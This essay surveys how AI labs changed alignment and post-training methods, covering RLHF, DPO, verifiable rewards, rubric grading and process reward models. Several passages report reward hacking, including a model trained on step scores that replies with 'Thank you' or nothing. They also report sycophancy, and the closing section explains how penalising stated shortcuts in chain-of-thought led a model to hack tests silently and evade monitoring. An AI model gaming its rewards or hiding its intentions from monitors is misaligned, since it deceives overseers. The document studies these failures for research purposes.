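A lab can easily drop a benchmark if the only consequence is a less familiar chart in its next announcement. Dropping it would be harder if a safety policy or a law required that particular test. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that guides its decisions about dangerous capabilities, encouraged the company to change tests. In the post that abandoned SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI described tracking progress in autonomous programming as an important part of the framework, which gave it a reason to replace an inaccurate test of programming ability.

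Such frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, for example how much it could help a novice make a biological weapon. They leave developers free to choose an alignment method, though a developer must still convince its own decision-makers that its safeguards work. That is easier with a method whose failures it has studied for years. A new method would need new evidence, which the developer may not have time to collect before a release deadline.

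European law is similarly general about which tests to use. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. It gives examples of suitable evaluations, including question sets, simulated tasks and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, but does not prescribe a particular benchmark or training method.

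The word "standardised" could become more important as standards bodies turn it into detailed procedures. A fixed procedure would make models easier to compare and stop labs from choosing only tests on which their models do well. It could also keep a faulty test in use. If the law had required results on SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI would have had to keep reporting them after concluding that almost a third of the tasks were broken.

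## How often have labs changed their alignment methods?

AI labs have changed their post-training methods roughly once a year since 2022. Most of the changes introduced a new source of scores, such as an AI judge or a checking program, and left the rest of the procedure alone. This history is a rough natural experiment on whether existing infrastructure locks labs into their methods. If the lock-in were strong, labs with the largest rater programmes and preference datasets should have changed last, and methods that don't use those assets should have spread slowly.

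*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the papers, technical reports and model cards that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba released with their models between 2022 and August 2025. These documents show when most of the changes in alignment methods during that period occurred. Reports from the Chinese developer DeepSeek add the best-documented account of a reasoning model and one of the fullest accounts of post-training in 2026.

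### Six changes of method

The table shows the time between the first paper on a method and the release of a model whose developer reported using that method. For each change of method, it also lists what labs could keep and what they replaced.

| Change | First paper | Reported use | Kept | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | InstructGPT, March 2022 (57 months) | supervised fine-tuning | no earlier alignment pipeline |
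| AI feedback guided by a constitution | December 2022 | Claude 2, July 2023 (7 months) | reward model, software, human labels for helpfulness | human labels for harmlessness |
| DPO | May 2023 | Mixtral, January 2024 (8 months); Llama 3, July 2024 (14 months) | preference data | reinforcement learning step |
| Reasoning over written safety policies | December 2024 | OpenAI's o-series, same month | fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | human-written safety examples |
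| Verifiable rewards | no single first paper | o1, September 2024; *Tulu 3*, November 2024; DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | training software | preference data and reward models, for reasoning tasks |
| Rubrics with LLM judges | July 2025 | DeepSeek-V4, 2026 (about a year) | training software | separate reward model, most human labels |

RLHF has the longest gap in the table, and every later gap is 14 months or less. Labs had no older alignment pipeline to replace, but for most of RLHF's gap they also had no language model good enough to make a useful assistant, since GPT-3 appeared only in 2020. A delay of several years is therefore not enough to show lock-in.

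Verifiable rewards have no clear starting date because reinforcement learning used scores computed by programs, such as the score in an Atari game, long before RLHF existed. Labs returned to the idea once language models could solve enough problems to learn from these rewards.

The short gaps may make labs look somewhat more open to new ideas than they are. A lab that invents a method can use it before publishing, as OpenAI did when it trained its o-series models to reason over written safety policies, an approach it calls deliberative alignment. DPO is a better test because it came from outside the labs, at Stanford University. The French startup Mistral adopted it in 8 months and Meta in 14. The table also leaves out methods that labs never adopted. Debate dates from 2018, and none of the pipelines described here includes it.

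### What Meta and Alibaba kept

According to Chalkidis, Meta collected about 1.4 million preference comparisons for Llama 2, while the dataset Anthropic published from its early RLHF work contains about 160,000. Despite its large investment in preference data, Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO a year later.

Meta's switch to DPO wasted little, because DPO learns from the same kind of comparisons as the method it replaced. Meta also kept training a reward model, though DPO does not need one. Meta changed the raters' work more than the data format. Some raters now edited the better answer after choosing it, which produced a ranking of three answers (edited, chosen and rejected) instead of two.

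Alibaba first trained Qwen 2 with DPO on a stored preference dataset. It then had the model generate new answers, used a reward model to select the best and worst, and trained on those pairs with DPO. This kept the comparisons on-policy without sending every new answer to a rater.

Both cases fit the first test for lock-in, which is whether methods spread faster when they reuse existing assets. Verifiable rewards are an exception, because they do not directly use preference data, yet two other developers published models trained with them within four months of o1. Either the developers could easily get the assets they lacked, or the gains were large enough to justify building them.

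The missing assets seem to have been fairly easy to get. *Tulu 3* took many of its problems from the training sets of existing benchmarks. DeepSeek collected 5,151 programming problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, but these competition sites do not publish the tests they use to judge solutions. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that the company had an earlier DeepSeek model write programs that generated possible tests. DeepSeek discarded any test that known correct solutions failed and, of the rest, kept those that caught known incorrect ones. Building a grader this way needs computing time and a capable model, but hardly any raters.

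### Did the labs with the most to protect move last?

OpenAI released a preview of o1, which reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. *Tulu 3* followed two months later and DeepSeek-R1 two months after that. OpenAI had turned RLHF into a product early and bought human feedback on a large scale, so inertia should have made it slow to change. Its early release counts against lock-in on the second test, that newcomers should switch before incumbents.

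The evidence has two weaknesses. OpenAI published few details of how it rewarded o1, so the comparison with DeepSeek-R1 relies partly on what the models can do. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the two together as models that excel where a program can check the answer. Release dates are also a poor guide to when each team started work.

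A more important limitation is that labs could add reasoning training to RLHF without replacing it, and lock-in should mainly discourage replacement. A lab that adds a stage of mathematics and programming problems can keep its preference data and its raters, and does not have to admit that its earlier spending was a mistake.

The pattern for DPO is slightly different. Mistral, a new company, reported using it six months before Meta did, which is the order expected under lock-in. But DPO is also simpler and cheaper to run than RLHF, which matters more to a startup than to Meta, and Meta may have started later only because of when it trained its next model.

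DeepSeek provides a clearer case of replacement. It trained separate reward models for R1 and then, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), stopped using conventional reward models. For tasks a program cannot check, the company wrote rubrics and had the model being trained grade its own answers. Reinforcement learning improved the model's grading along with its answers. DeepSeek says this method scored answers robustly and gave better results with minimal human annotation.

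However, DeepSeek had less to lose by changing methods than Meta or OpenAI, because its earlier preference data had cost little. For R1's helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek-V3 judged pairs of answers in place of human raters. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order because LLM judges can favour whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek averaged the four judgments, dropped pairs without a clear winner and kept 66,000. If a person took five minutes per pair, judging those 66,000 pairs once would take 5,500 hours.

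### Cheap labels fit two explanations

The fourth test for lock-in is whether methods spread once the labels they need become cheap. The spread of AI judgments from Anthropic's constitution to DeepSeek's 66,000 pairs meets that test, but any lab trying to save money would also have adopted them. AI-labelled pairs have the same format as human-labelled ones, so a lab can spend less on raters and keep its reward models and software.

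The two explanations lead to different predictions about what a lab will do when cheap labels are available in more than one format. An LLM judge can compare two answers or grade one answer against a rubric. If the old format kept labs from changing methods, they would have continued to collect comparisons from the judge. DeepSeek used an LLM judge to make comparisons for R1 in 2025 and moved to rubrics for V4 in 2026, although comparisons had not become any harder to produce. In this case, the old format did not prevent a change for long.

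Other developers have made similar changes. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 as well as DeepSeek-V4. The GLM-5 report lists creativity, expressiveness and consistency over long dialogues among its criteria for chat and role-playing. Shan and Shao also warn that developers often document these practices only partially, so readers can't tell how much of each model's training used rubrics.

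### Reasoning changed faster than alignment

A lab can change how it trains a model to do mathematics without changing how it trains the model to be helpful, honest or safe. DeepSeek-R1 is an example of how differently the two kinds of training developed.

DeepSeek began with R1-Zero, an experimental version trained with no human examples of reasoning and no reward model. The model attempted each problem 16 times. A program gave it equally weighted rewards for a correct final answer and for separating its reasoning from that answer in the required format. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

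R1-Zero was a poor assistant, however. It mixed Chinese and English in a single answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it did less well at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, R1, in four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of readable solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model imitated them, and people checked the results.
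2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with automatic rewards, including one for staying in a single language.
3. More supervised fine-tuning, on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, some of them reused from DeepSeek-V3.
4. Reinforcement learning on both reasoning and general tasks, with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek kept the language reward even though it slightly lowered the model's performance, because people find consistent answers easier to read. This was an alignment decision in the everyday sense. If DeepSeek had considered only correctness, it would have dropped the reward.

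The fourth stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) suggests that DeepSeek also waited to introduce preferences so that it could first establish the model's initially fragile reasoning skills with automatic rewards.

DeepSeek broke sharply with RLHF when it trained R1 on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming, where it used no reward models, even to score individual steps. It kept reward models for general behaviour, where its training was fairly conventional. The reinforcement learning data contained about 80,000 problems with checkable answers and 66,000 general prompts. DeepSeek also trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

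Alignment training at other labs also changed in smaller steps. To reduce the need for human labels, Anthropic in 2022 and OpenAI in 2024 both used a model's judgment guided by a written text, which was a constitution at Anthropic and a set of safety policies at OpenAI. In May 2025 Alibaba still described a preference alignment stage for Qwen 3, aimed at helpfulness, engagement and style. The aims of alignment have hardly changed. Chalkidis traces almost every developer's aims to a 2021 proposal from Anthropic that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless.

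A lab's quick adoption of verifiable rewards is weak evidence that it would quickly adopt a better alignment method. Verifiable rewards raised scores on a well-known competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, which is hard to ignore. An improvement in honesty may be just as valuable, but it is harder to measure, so a lab needs some other reason to believe it is real.

### What stayed the same

Nearly all these methods have the same goal, which is to change the model so that its answers earn a higher average score:

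maximise the average of R(prompt, answer)

Yang and colleagues distinguish the source of the reward from the algorithm that uses it to update the model. Labs have changed both since 2022. Rewards have come from reward models fitted to human or AI choices, from programs that check responses, and from rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* describes RLHF, verifiable rewards and rubrics all as ways of rewarding the responses a model generates.

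Labs have also changed the algorithm. The original RLHF pipeline used PPO, but DeepSeek used GRPO instead. When DeepSeek compared the two on a mathematics benchmark, PPO did much worse than GRPO with one setting at its usual default, but nearly as well after the company tuned that setting. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because it doesn't need PPO's value model, which takes extra memory and computing time. Comparisons like this need care, because one badly chosen setting could have made PPO look much weaker than it is.

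DeepSeek could make this change cheaply. Its training software was modular, and the same part of it ran PPO, GRPO and DPO.

In all these variants of reinforcement learning, the score usually applies to the whole answer, so a low score discourages the good parts along with the bad. *PaperGym* (2026) identifies this uniform treatment of every word as a weakness of GRPO.

Rubrics could be more precise, because one criterion might cover the opening of a story and another the ending. But *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the usual methods add up the scores on all the criteria and apply the total to the entire response. It adds that a rubric can reward signs of effort, such as rechecking a calculation, and that models learn to produce more of them without improving the answer. DPO needs no explicit score, but it also learns from comparisons of whole answers.

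### A partial exception in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4 departs most from this pattern. For its previous model, V3.2, DeepSeek had used a final stage of reinforcement learning that mixed many kinds of task. For V4, it replaced that stage with on-policy distillation. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming. The final model then generated its own answers and learned from the probabilities the specialists assigned to each possible next word.

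The training minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences, the measure that also appears in RLHF's drift penalty:

w₁ × KL(student, specialist 1) + w₂ × KL(student, specialist 2) + …

Suppose the student has written "the bear waved to the" and gives "seal" a probability of 20% and "crab" 80%, while a specialist gives "seal" 80% and "crab" 20%. The divergence at this word is

0.2 × log(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 0.83

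It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the specialist's. The student therefore gets a correction at every word, without waiting for a score on the whole story.

DeepSeek could have fitted this method into its existing reinforcement learning software, as earlier projects had, by turning the difference between student and specialist at the chosen word into a reward for that word. But it found that this shortcut gave noisy estimates and often made training unstable. It instead compared student and specialist across all of the more than 100,000 possible next words, and wrote new software to do this with specialists that could each have trillions of parameters. This is direct evidence that a lab will build unfamiliar infrastructure when it expects a better result.

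Even this change kept most of the older scheme. DeepSeek had trained the specialists with GRPO, using rewards on their outputs and settings close to those of its earlier models. It also built the new software on the framework it had developed for V3.2.

The survival of whole-answer scoring fits lock-in better than anything else in this history. Labs have replaced the judge, the labels and the algorithm but still score finished answers, which standard training libraries handle most easily. Yet there is reason to prefer this method whatever the software, because users receive the finished answer, and a person, program or LLM judge can assess it without first defining the steps or identifying which one caused a mistake.

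### Does RLHF persist because comparison is easy?

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, explain RLHF's success differently, arguing that it dominates because it "wins the in-loop annotation game". A rater can compare two answers and choose one immediately, while training is under way. Kazeev and Phan would rather judge advice by its results, such as whether a business plan produces a working business.

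Raters' judgments are available much sooner than real-world outcomes. If a rater needs five minutes to compare two business plans, the lab can have the result the same day. If the businesses take two years to succeed or fail and the lab trains a new model every six months, it will have trained four more models by the time it learns the outcome. The new models will write different plans, so the evidence may be out of date.

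Kazeev and Phan argue that quick comparisons encourage sycophancy, because raters who are not experts tend to reward fluency, confidence and length, and people generally prefer agreement to correction. Labs then have to treat the sycophancy as a defect and try to remove it.

One reply is that RLHF persists because it produces models people want to use. Kazeev and Phan themselves discuss the commercial form of this objection, which is that an assistant has to meet its users' expectations or they may abandon it. Lambert argues more technically that nobody can write down a formula for everything people want from an answer, so preference data provide information that is difficult to get in any other way. R1-Zero supports this reply, because training on correct answers alone made it strong at mathematics, but few people would have enjoyed using it.

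Kazeev and Phan respond that an annotation method can be commercially convenient without producing good results. They make the claim about annotation in one sentence and do not test it, but the chronology offers some support. Labs first moved away from RLHF in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer became cheaper than comparing two answers. They began to do so in open-ended tasks once LLM judges could apply rubrics cheaply. But the reply predicts much the same pattern, because the cheaper checks in mathematics were also more accurate.

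DeepSeek's response to reward hacking helps to separate the two explanations. It knew that preference-based rewards led to reward hacking when used for too long, but it still used them, only for the last 400 steps. It would have had little reason to restrict them so tightly if it had cared only about easy annotation, and rewards that always worked well could have been used throughout. The most natural reading is that they were useful in small amounts and that DeepSeek had nothing better for general behaviour until it developed its rubric-based grader for V4.

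Ease of annotation is also different from lock-in. A new lab with no raters, data or software would find comparisons just as easy to collect as OpenAI did in 2022. If RLHF spread for this reason, its advantage came from the task it gave annotators and would have existed before anyone built infrastructure around it. The infrastructure could have added to that advantage later by making the method even easier to use.

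### What do human preferences still do?

Human preferences still have a role, but a smaller and less visible one than in 2022. DeepSeek-V4's grader learned from some human annotations. Anthropic's earlier documentation listed choosing preferred answers, evaluating answers by various criteria and searching for safety problems among data workers' tasks, and its May 2025 documentation for Claude 4 describes these workers in much the same way. Lambert writes that labs now also use people heavily to write prompts and very difficult problems, so a lab that buys fewer comparisons may still employ many experts.

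Replacing human judgment also changes which mistakes a lab is likely to miss. In DeepSeek-V4, the same model writes the answers and grades them. If it has wrongly learned that seals are fish, it may repeat the error in a story and then grade the story as fully accurate. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and reward hacking as it depends less on independent evidence. This risk alone may justify keeping some human judgments, even when a model's judgments are cheaper and usually as good.

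### What labs do not disclose

Lambert says that people outside the labs don't know the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models. He also notes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data along with an account of how it collected them.

Chalkidis found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published detailed information about human feedback for their early models and far less for later ones. He asked ten questions about each series of models, including who the raters were, how many comparisons they made and how the developer used them, and graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account). OpenAI reported collecting more comparisons for GPT-4 but did not say how many. The reports on GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not explain how human feedback entered the training, and Chalkidis could not establish whether GPT-5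 used any.

Commercial secrecy is the obvious explanation, but Chalkidis suggests others. Developers have turned their attention to reasoning, agents, images and speech, and now discuss alignment in their reports mainly in connection with testing. Labs may also have little new to say about human feedback, or may have replaced much of it with AI feedback. Having little new to say would fit lock-in, while a move to AI feedback would be evidence against it. The published documents don't show which is the case.

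A lab may use a method for months before reporting it, so the true adoption times could be shorter than those in the table. Labs may also have made changes that they never reported, so the true number of changes could be higher. The record is fullest for developers that release their models' weights, such as DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, and thinner for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have probably invested more in human feedback. If one of those three tried debate or step-by-step rewards on a large model and then abandoned the method, the reason may be known only inside the company.

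## Was process supervision held back by a lack of labels?

Process supervision has one of the fullest public records of the alternatives that labs have mostly left unused, and researchers who work on it usually blame its limited use on the difficulty of getting labels. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write that experts have to annotate every reasoning step, which makes the method costly and hard to scale. Labels have become much cheaper since 2023, so if that was the main obstacle, labs should have taken up process supervision as prices fell.

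### How a process reward model works

Suppose a question asks what percentage of a school's 64 pupils walk to school if 16 of them do. A language model answers in three steps:

1. The fraction of pupils who walk is 16/64.
2. Crossing out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64 leaves 1/4.
3. As a percentage, 1/4 is 25%.

The answer is correct, but step 2 is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. The same trick would turn 12/24 into 1/4. A program that checks only the final answer gives this solution full marks, so training on that check makes the model more likely to use the false rule.

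A process reward model (PRM) scores each step instead. Developers build one much like an ordinary reward model, but train it on labelled steps to output the probability that each step is correct. Once a solution has gone wrong, it is often unclear whether the later steps should count as correct, so Gadetsky and colleagues train their model to predict only where the first mistake is. If a PRM gives the three steps above probabilities of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.60, its probability that the first mistake is in step 2 is

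0.98 × (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.88

If an annotator has marked step 2 as the first mistake, training pushes this number up.

Developers can use the finished PRM to choose among many solutions, for example by picking the one whose worst step scores highest. The solution above would score 0.10 and rank below any solution whose worst step scored 0.80. Developers can also use the step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which is riskier because the language model can learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes.

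### Two early successes

In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on the steps of a solution (process supervision) with feedback on the final answer alone, using school-level math word problems. The two methods produced about the same number of correct answers, and feedback on final answers needed fewer labels. But process supervision reduced the share of correct answers reached by faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work.

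OpenAI made a stronger case a year later with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), for which Hunter Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written solutions. Their PRM then chose among many solutions to each problem in a subset of the MATH test of competition problems. It picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues used the PRM only to choose solutions and did not train the language model on its scores.

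Those labels were probably not expensive for OpenAI. If each took 30 seconds and the annotators cost $60 an hour, the whole set would take about 6,700 hours and cost $400,000, which is less than the small preference-data contract that Lambert describes. Even if the true cost was five times as high, $2 million is about 0.04% of what Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. OpenAI also published the labels as PRM800K, so other labs could get them for free from 2023.

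The dataset covers only mathematics, and its solutions came from one OpenAI model, so the labels can become less useful as models change, just as preference data can. A lab that relied on human step labels might therefore have to buy more for each new subject and each new generation of models. The cost would add up, but it would be similar to what labs already pay for preference comparisons.

### Why DeepSeek rejected step scores

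DeepSeek tried PRMs early in its work on R1 and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It gives three reasons:

- Outside simple cases, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be unsatisfactory, and human labelling does not scale.
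- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the pipeline.

Of the three problems, only the difficulty of labelling concerns annotation, and more labels would not have solved the other two. Steps are harder to define for reasoning models, which often try an idea, notice a mistake and go back. DeepSeek similarly says that PPO's value model struggles with long answers because the reasoning model may later revise or contradict what it has written. A wrong step that leads the model to discover its mistake may be worth keeping, but a PRM that scores each step for correctness would discourage it.

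DeepSeek found PRMs good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search through solutions, but judged their benefits too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It gave no measurements to support this judgment, and said that its failure does not rule out success by others.

DeepSeek is unlikely to have given up on process supervision because it didn't know how to get cheap labels. R1 researchers Peiyi Wang and Runxin Xu had also worked on Math-Shepherd, the best-known early method for labelling steps without human annotators. DeepSeek had about as much relevant experience as anyone, and still chose to check only final answers.

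The complaint about a more complicated pipeline does not depend on what DeepSeek had already built, because a new lab would also have to maintain a second model during training. The complaint does resemble lock-in, since any addition seems burdensome when the existing pipeline is simple.

### What the first cheap labels could do

Math-Shepherd (late 2023) labels steps automatically by how often sampled continuations reach the right answer. This method can label bad steps as good. In the example about the pupils, crossing out the sixes leaves 1/4, so almost every continuation from step 2 will reach 25% and the program will label the step as good. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) cites this weakness as a reason to look for other labels. The method also takes a lot of computing, since a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations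 at eight per step.

ProcessBench shows how much accuracy was lost. In this test, a model must find the first mistake in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, and a model that approves everything gets zero. Fan and colleagues list two PRMs built from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The one trained on PRM800K's human labels scores 56.5, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scores 28.9.

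The cheaper labels worked much better for choosing between answers. Gadetsky and colleagues had several PRMs pick the best of eight solutions to problems from three mathematics tests. A Math-Shepherd PRM and one trained on PRM800K both picked correct solutions 60.4% of the time, while perfect choices would have scored 69.1%. A PRM can evidently identify a promising solution without locating mistakes precisely. So by 2024, labs didn't need to pay annotators to get step labels good enough for ranking answers.

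PRIME, which Ganqu Cui and colleagues published in February 2025, needs only labels for whether each final answer is right. The reward for a solution is β × log(p/p₀), the same expression that DPO uses, where p is the solution's probability after training and p₀ its probability before. Because the logarithm of a solution's probability is a sum over its words, the reward can be divided between the steps. If training has halved the probability of step 2, for example, that step's reward is β × log(0.5), which is negative.

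PRIME's practical gain was small. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRIME's model averaged 48.9% on five mathematics tests, compared with 48.0% for a model trained from the same starting point with answer checks alone. PRIME also still relied on answer checks, so a lab that adopted it would have been adding to verifiable rewards, not replacing them.

### Why training on step scores collapsed

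Cheng and colleagues then investigated why PRMs that were good at choosing answers worked badly as rewards. They trained a PRM on PRM800K that scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best score in the original benchmark. When they used it in reinforcement learning in the standard way, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on the five tests, down from 39.5% before training.

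The cause was the way reinforcement learning normally assigns credit, in which each step is credited with its own score plus all later scores. The table applies this rule to one of their examples, an incorrect nine-step solution. The first three steps discuss how to approach the problem, and the other six attempt to solve it. The last row shows the simplest form of the remedy, in which every step up to the worst one gets the worst score and later steps get zero.

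| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM's score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Credit by adding scores | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Credit by worst score | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the scores encourages the discussion and discourages the attempt, so the model learned to talk about problems without solving them. The worst-score rule, which Cheng and colleagues call PURE, makes the whole approach less likely, much as if a program had rejected the final answer. Their software uses a smoother version that gives low scores the most weight and needs only a small change to existing code.

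PURE made training stable for more than 200 updates. With step scores alone, the model averaged 49.3% on the five tests, compared with 48.3% for answer checks alone, and it reached the same accuracy on one test in about 30% as many updates. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from one small test, AMC23, and without that test all three averages lie between 45% and 46%. With two other starting models, though, the combination beat answer checks alone by 2.7 and 3.8 points.

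Reward hacking still returned when the model was trained on step scores alone. After about 270 updates, it began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step without access to later ones, and a polite remark contains no mathematical mistake. Cheng and colleagues saw this hacking in every run that relied only on the PRM, and concluded that it was inevitable.

This is good evidence for DeepSeek's third reason, and a lack of labels does not easily explain it, because the PRM was trained on the largest well-known set of human step labels and was unusually good at finding mistakes. However, those labels were for another model's solutions, and Cheng and colleagues suggest retraining the PRM as the language model changes. Fresh labels might therefore have delayed the hacking, but they would have required the more complicated pipeline that DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

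### Step scorers that need no step labels

In May 2026 Gadetsky and colleagues removed the need for the remaining labels by training a PRM with neither human labels nor correct answers. Their method inserts a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and uses an ordinary language model to compute how probable those signs are. If the model assigns a high probability to "plus, minus" after the first two steps about the pupils, it has in effect located the mistake. The method judges several solutions together, which is more reliable, and then trains the PRM to agree with the judgments. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for an otherwise identical PRM trained on human labels.

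The two PRMs were almost equally good at choosing the best of eight answers, at 60.1% and 60.0%. In reinforcement learning, the one trained without human labels did better. Training on the human-labelled PRM collapsed within 50 updates for one 7-billion-parameter model, even with PURE's worst-score rule. Training on the unsupervised PRM finished without visible hacking, and the resulting model beat one trained with answer checks by an average of nearly 2 points across three tests. For a smaller model, the advantage was about 4 points. A third model eventually learned to exploit both PRMs.

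Gadetsky and colleagues can't fully explain why their PRM was harder to exploit. Their result contradicts the claim that hacking is inevitable, at least for training runs of this length. It also counts against the idea that a lack of human labels held process supervision back, because adding human labels made the reward worse with the same data and design.

Fan and colleagues took a different approach in September 2026 with a method called TIPS. A language model reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step and then predicts whether the answer is correct. Training rewards only that prediction. Checking the steps helps the model predict correctly, so it gets better at checking them. Trained on 3,200 solutions marked right or wrong, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench.

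The table compares ways of producing a step scorer. The underlying models differ in size and age, so only large differences mean much.

| Step scorer | Labels it learned from | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on PRM800K | human labels on steps | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd's method | sampled continuations | 28.9 |
| PRIME's first-stage PRM | right or wrong answers | 34.5 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues' PRM | none | about 48 |
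| TIPS | right or wrong answers | 85.2 |
| OpenAI's o1-mini, given only instructions | no step-scoring training | 87.9 |

The last row shows that o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024, finds mistakes in these solutions better than any of the specially trained PRMs. From then on, OpenAI could have used it to produce accurate step labels for mathematics in any quantity. Other labs could have done the same a little later with their own reasoning models.

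TIPS was much less effective outside mathematics. In records of agents using software tools, the same 4-billion-parameter model found the first mistake 49.1% of the time after training, up from 43.7%. Fan and colleagues explain when the method should work with an inequality, which in words is

information about steps ≥ doubt about the outcome − error in predicting it − doubt left once the steps are known

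Suppose a solution is equally likely to be right or wrong, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the model predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time, which leaves at most 0.47 bits. In mathematics, knowing which steps are valid almost settles whether the answer is right. If that knowledge leaves only 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the model's reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps. An agent can make a harmless mistake or fail through bad luck, so knowing which of its steps are valid might still leave 0.6 bits. The lower bound is then negative and guarantees nothing. This is close to DeepSeek's complaint that steps are hard to define in general reasoning.

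### Do leading labs use step scores now?

Alibaba built and published PRMs with up to 72 billion parameters, so at least one large developer has had both the labels and the skill to use them. But a published PRM is not evidence that a lab trained its main assistant on step scores. DeepSeek's account of V4 describes no step-level reward. The word-by-word feedback in V4's final stage does provide some of the detail that process supervision was meant to provide, and it doesn't require anyone to define a step.

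OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little about their rewards to settle the question for them, and they may score steps in mathematics or programming without saying so. No wave of announcements of models trained with process supervision followed Math-Shepherd, PRIME or PURE, while several developers announced models trained with verifiable rewards in the same period.

### A safety reason to leave the reasoning alone

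Labs have another reason to be careful about rewarding a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people and programs can read this reasoning for signs that the model intends to misbehave. They see such monitoring as a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile safeguard, and advise developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

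A reward could damage the safeguard. Suppose, for example, that a model earns 1 point when its code passes all the tests. An honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time and earns 0.4 on average, while a shortcut that exploits the tests always earns 1. If the developer subtracts 0.8 whenever the model mentions a shortcut in its reasoning, an openly planned shortcut earns only 0.2, less than an honest attempt. But a shortcut that the model never mentions still earns 1, so training favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

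Google found this pattern by accident in a small training run that did not contribute to any released model (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with reward hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but the hacking continued, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

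Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), adds that signs of hacking in the solutions themselves increased by 26% during the run. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled. The report also describes a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and there the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause of the drop in mentions, though this comparison rests on two runs.

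Checking a step for correctness is different from penalising a stated intention. A PRM that rejects the crossed-out sixes is penalising a mathematical error, which the model can fix by simplifying the fraction properly. But "I'll just make the tests pass" is an honest description of what the model is about to do, and the model can avoid a penalty for writing it by leaving the intention unstated.

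In practice the two can overlap. A general-purpose PRM might give a low score to a step that plans a shortcut, only because the plan does not solve the problem, which would have the same effect as Google's penalty. Even in mathematics, a model could learn to write tidy steps that do not reflect how it found the answer. Developers could reduce this risk by scoring only the solution that the user sees, not the reasoning before it. They would get less detailed feedback, but would still catch the crossed-out sixes if those appeared in the solution.

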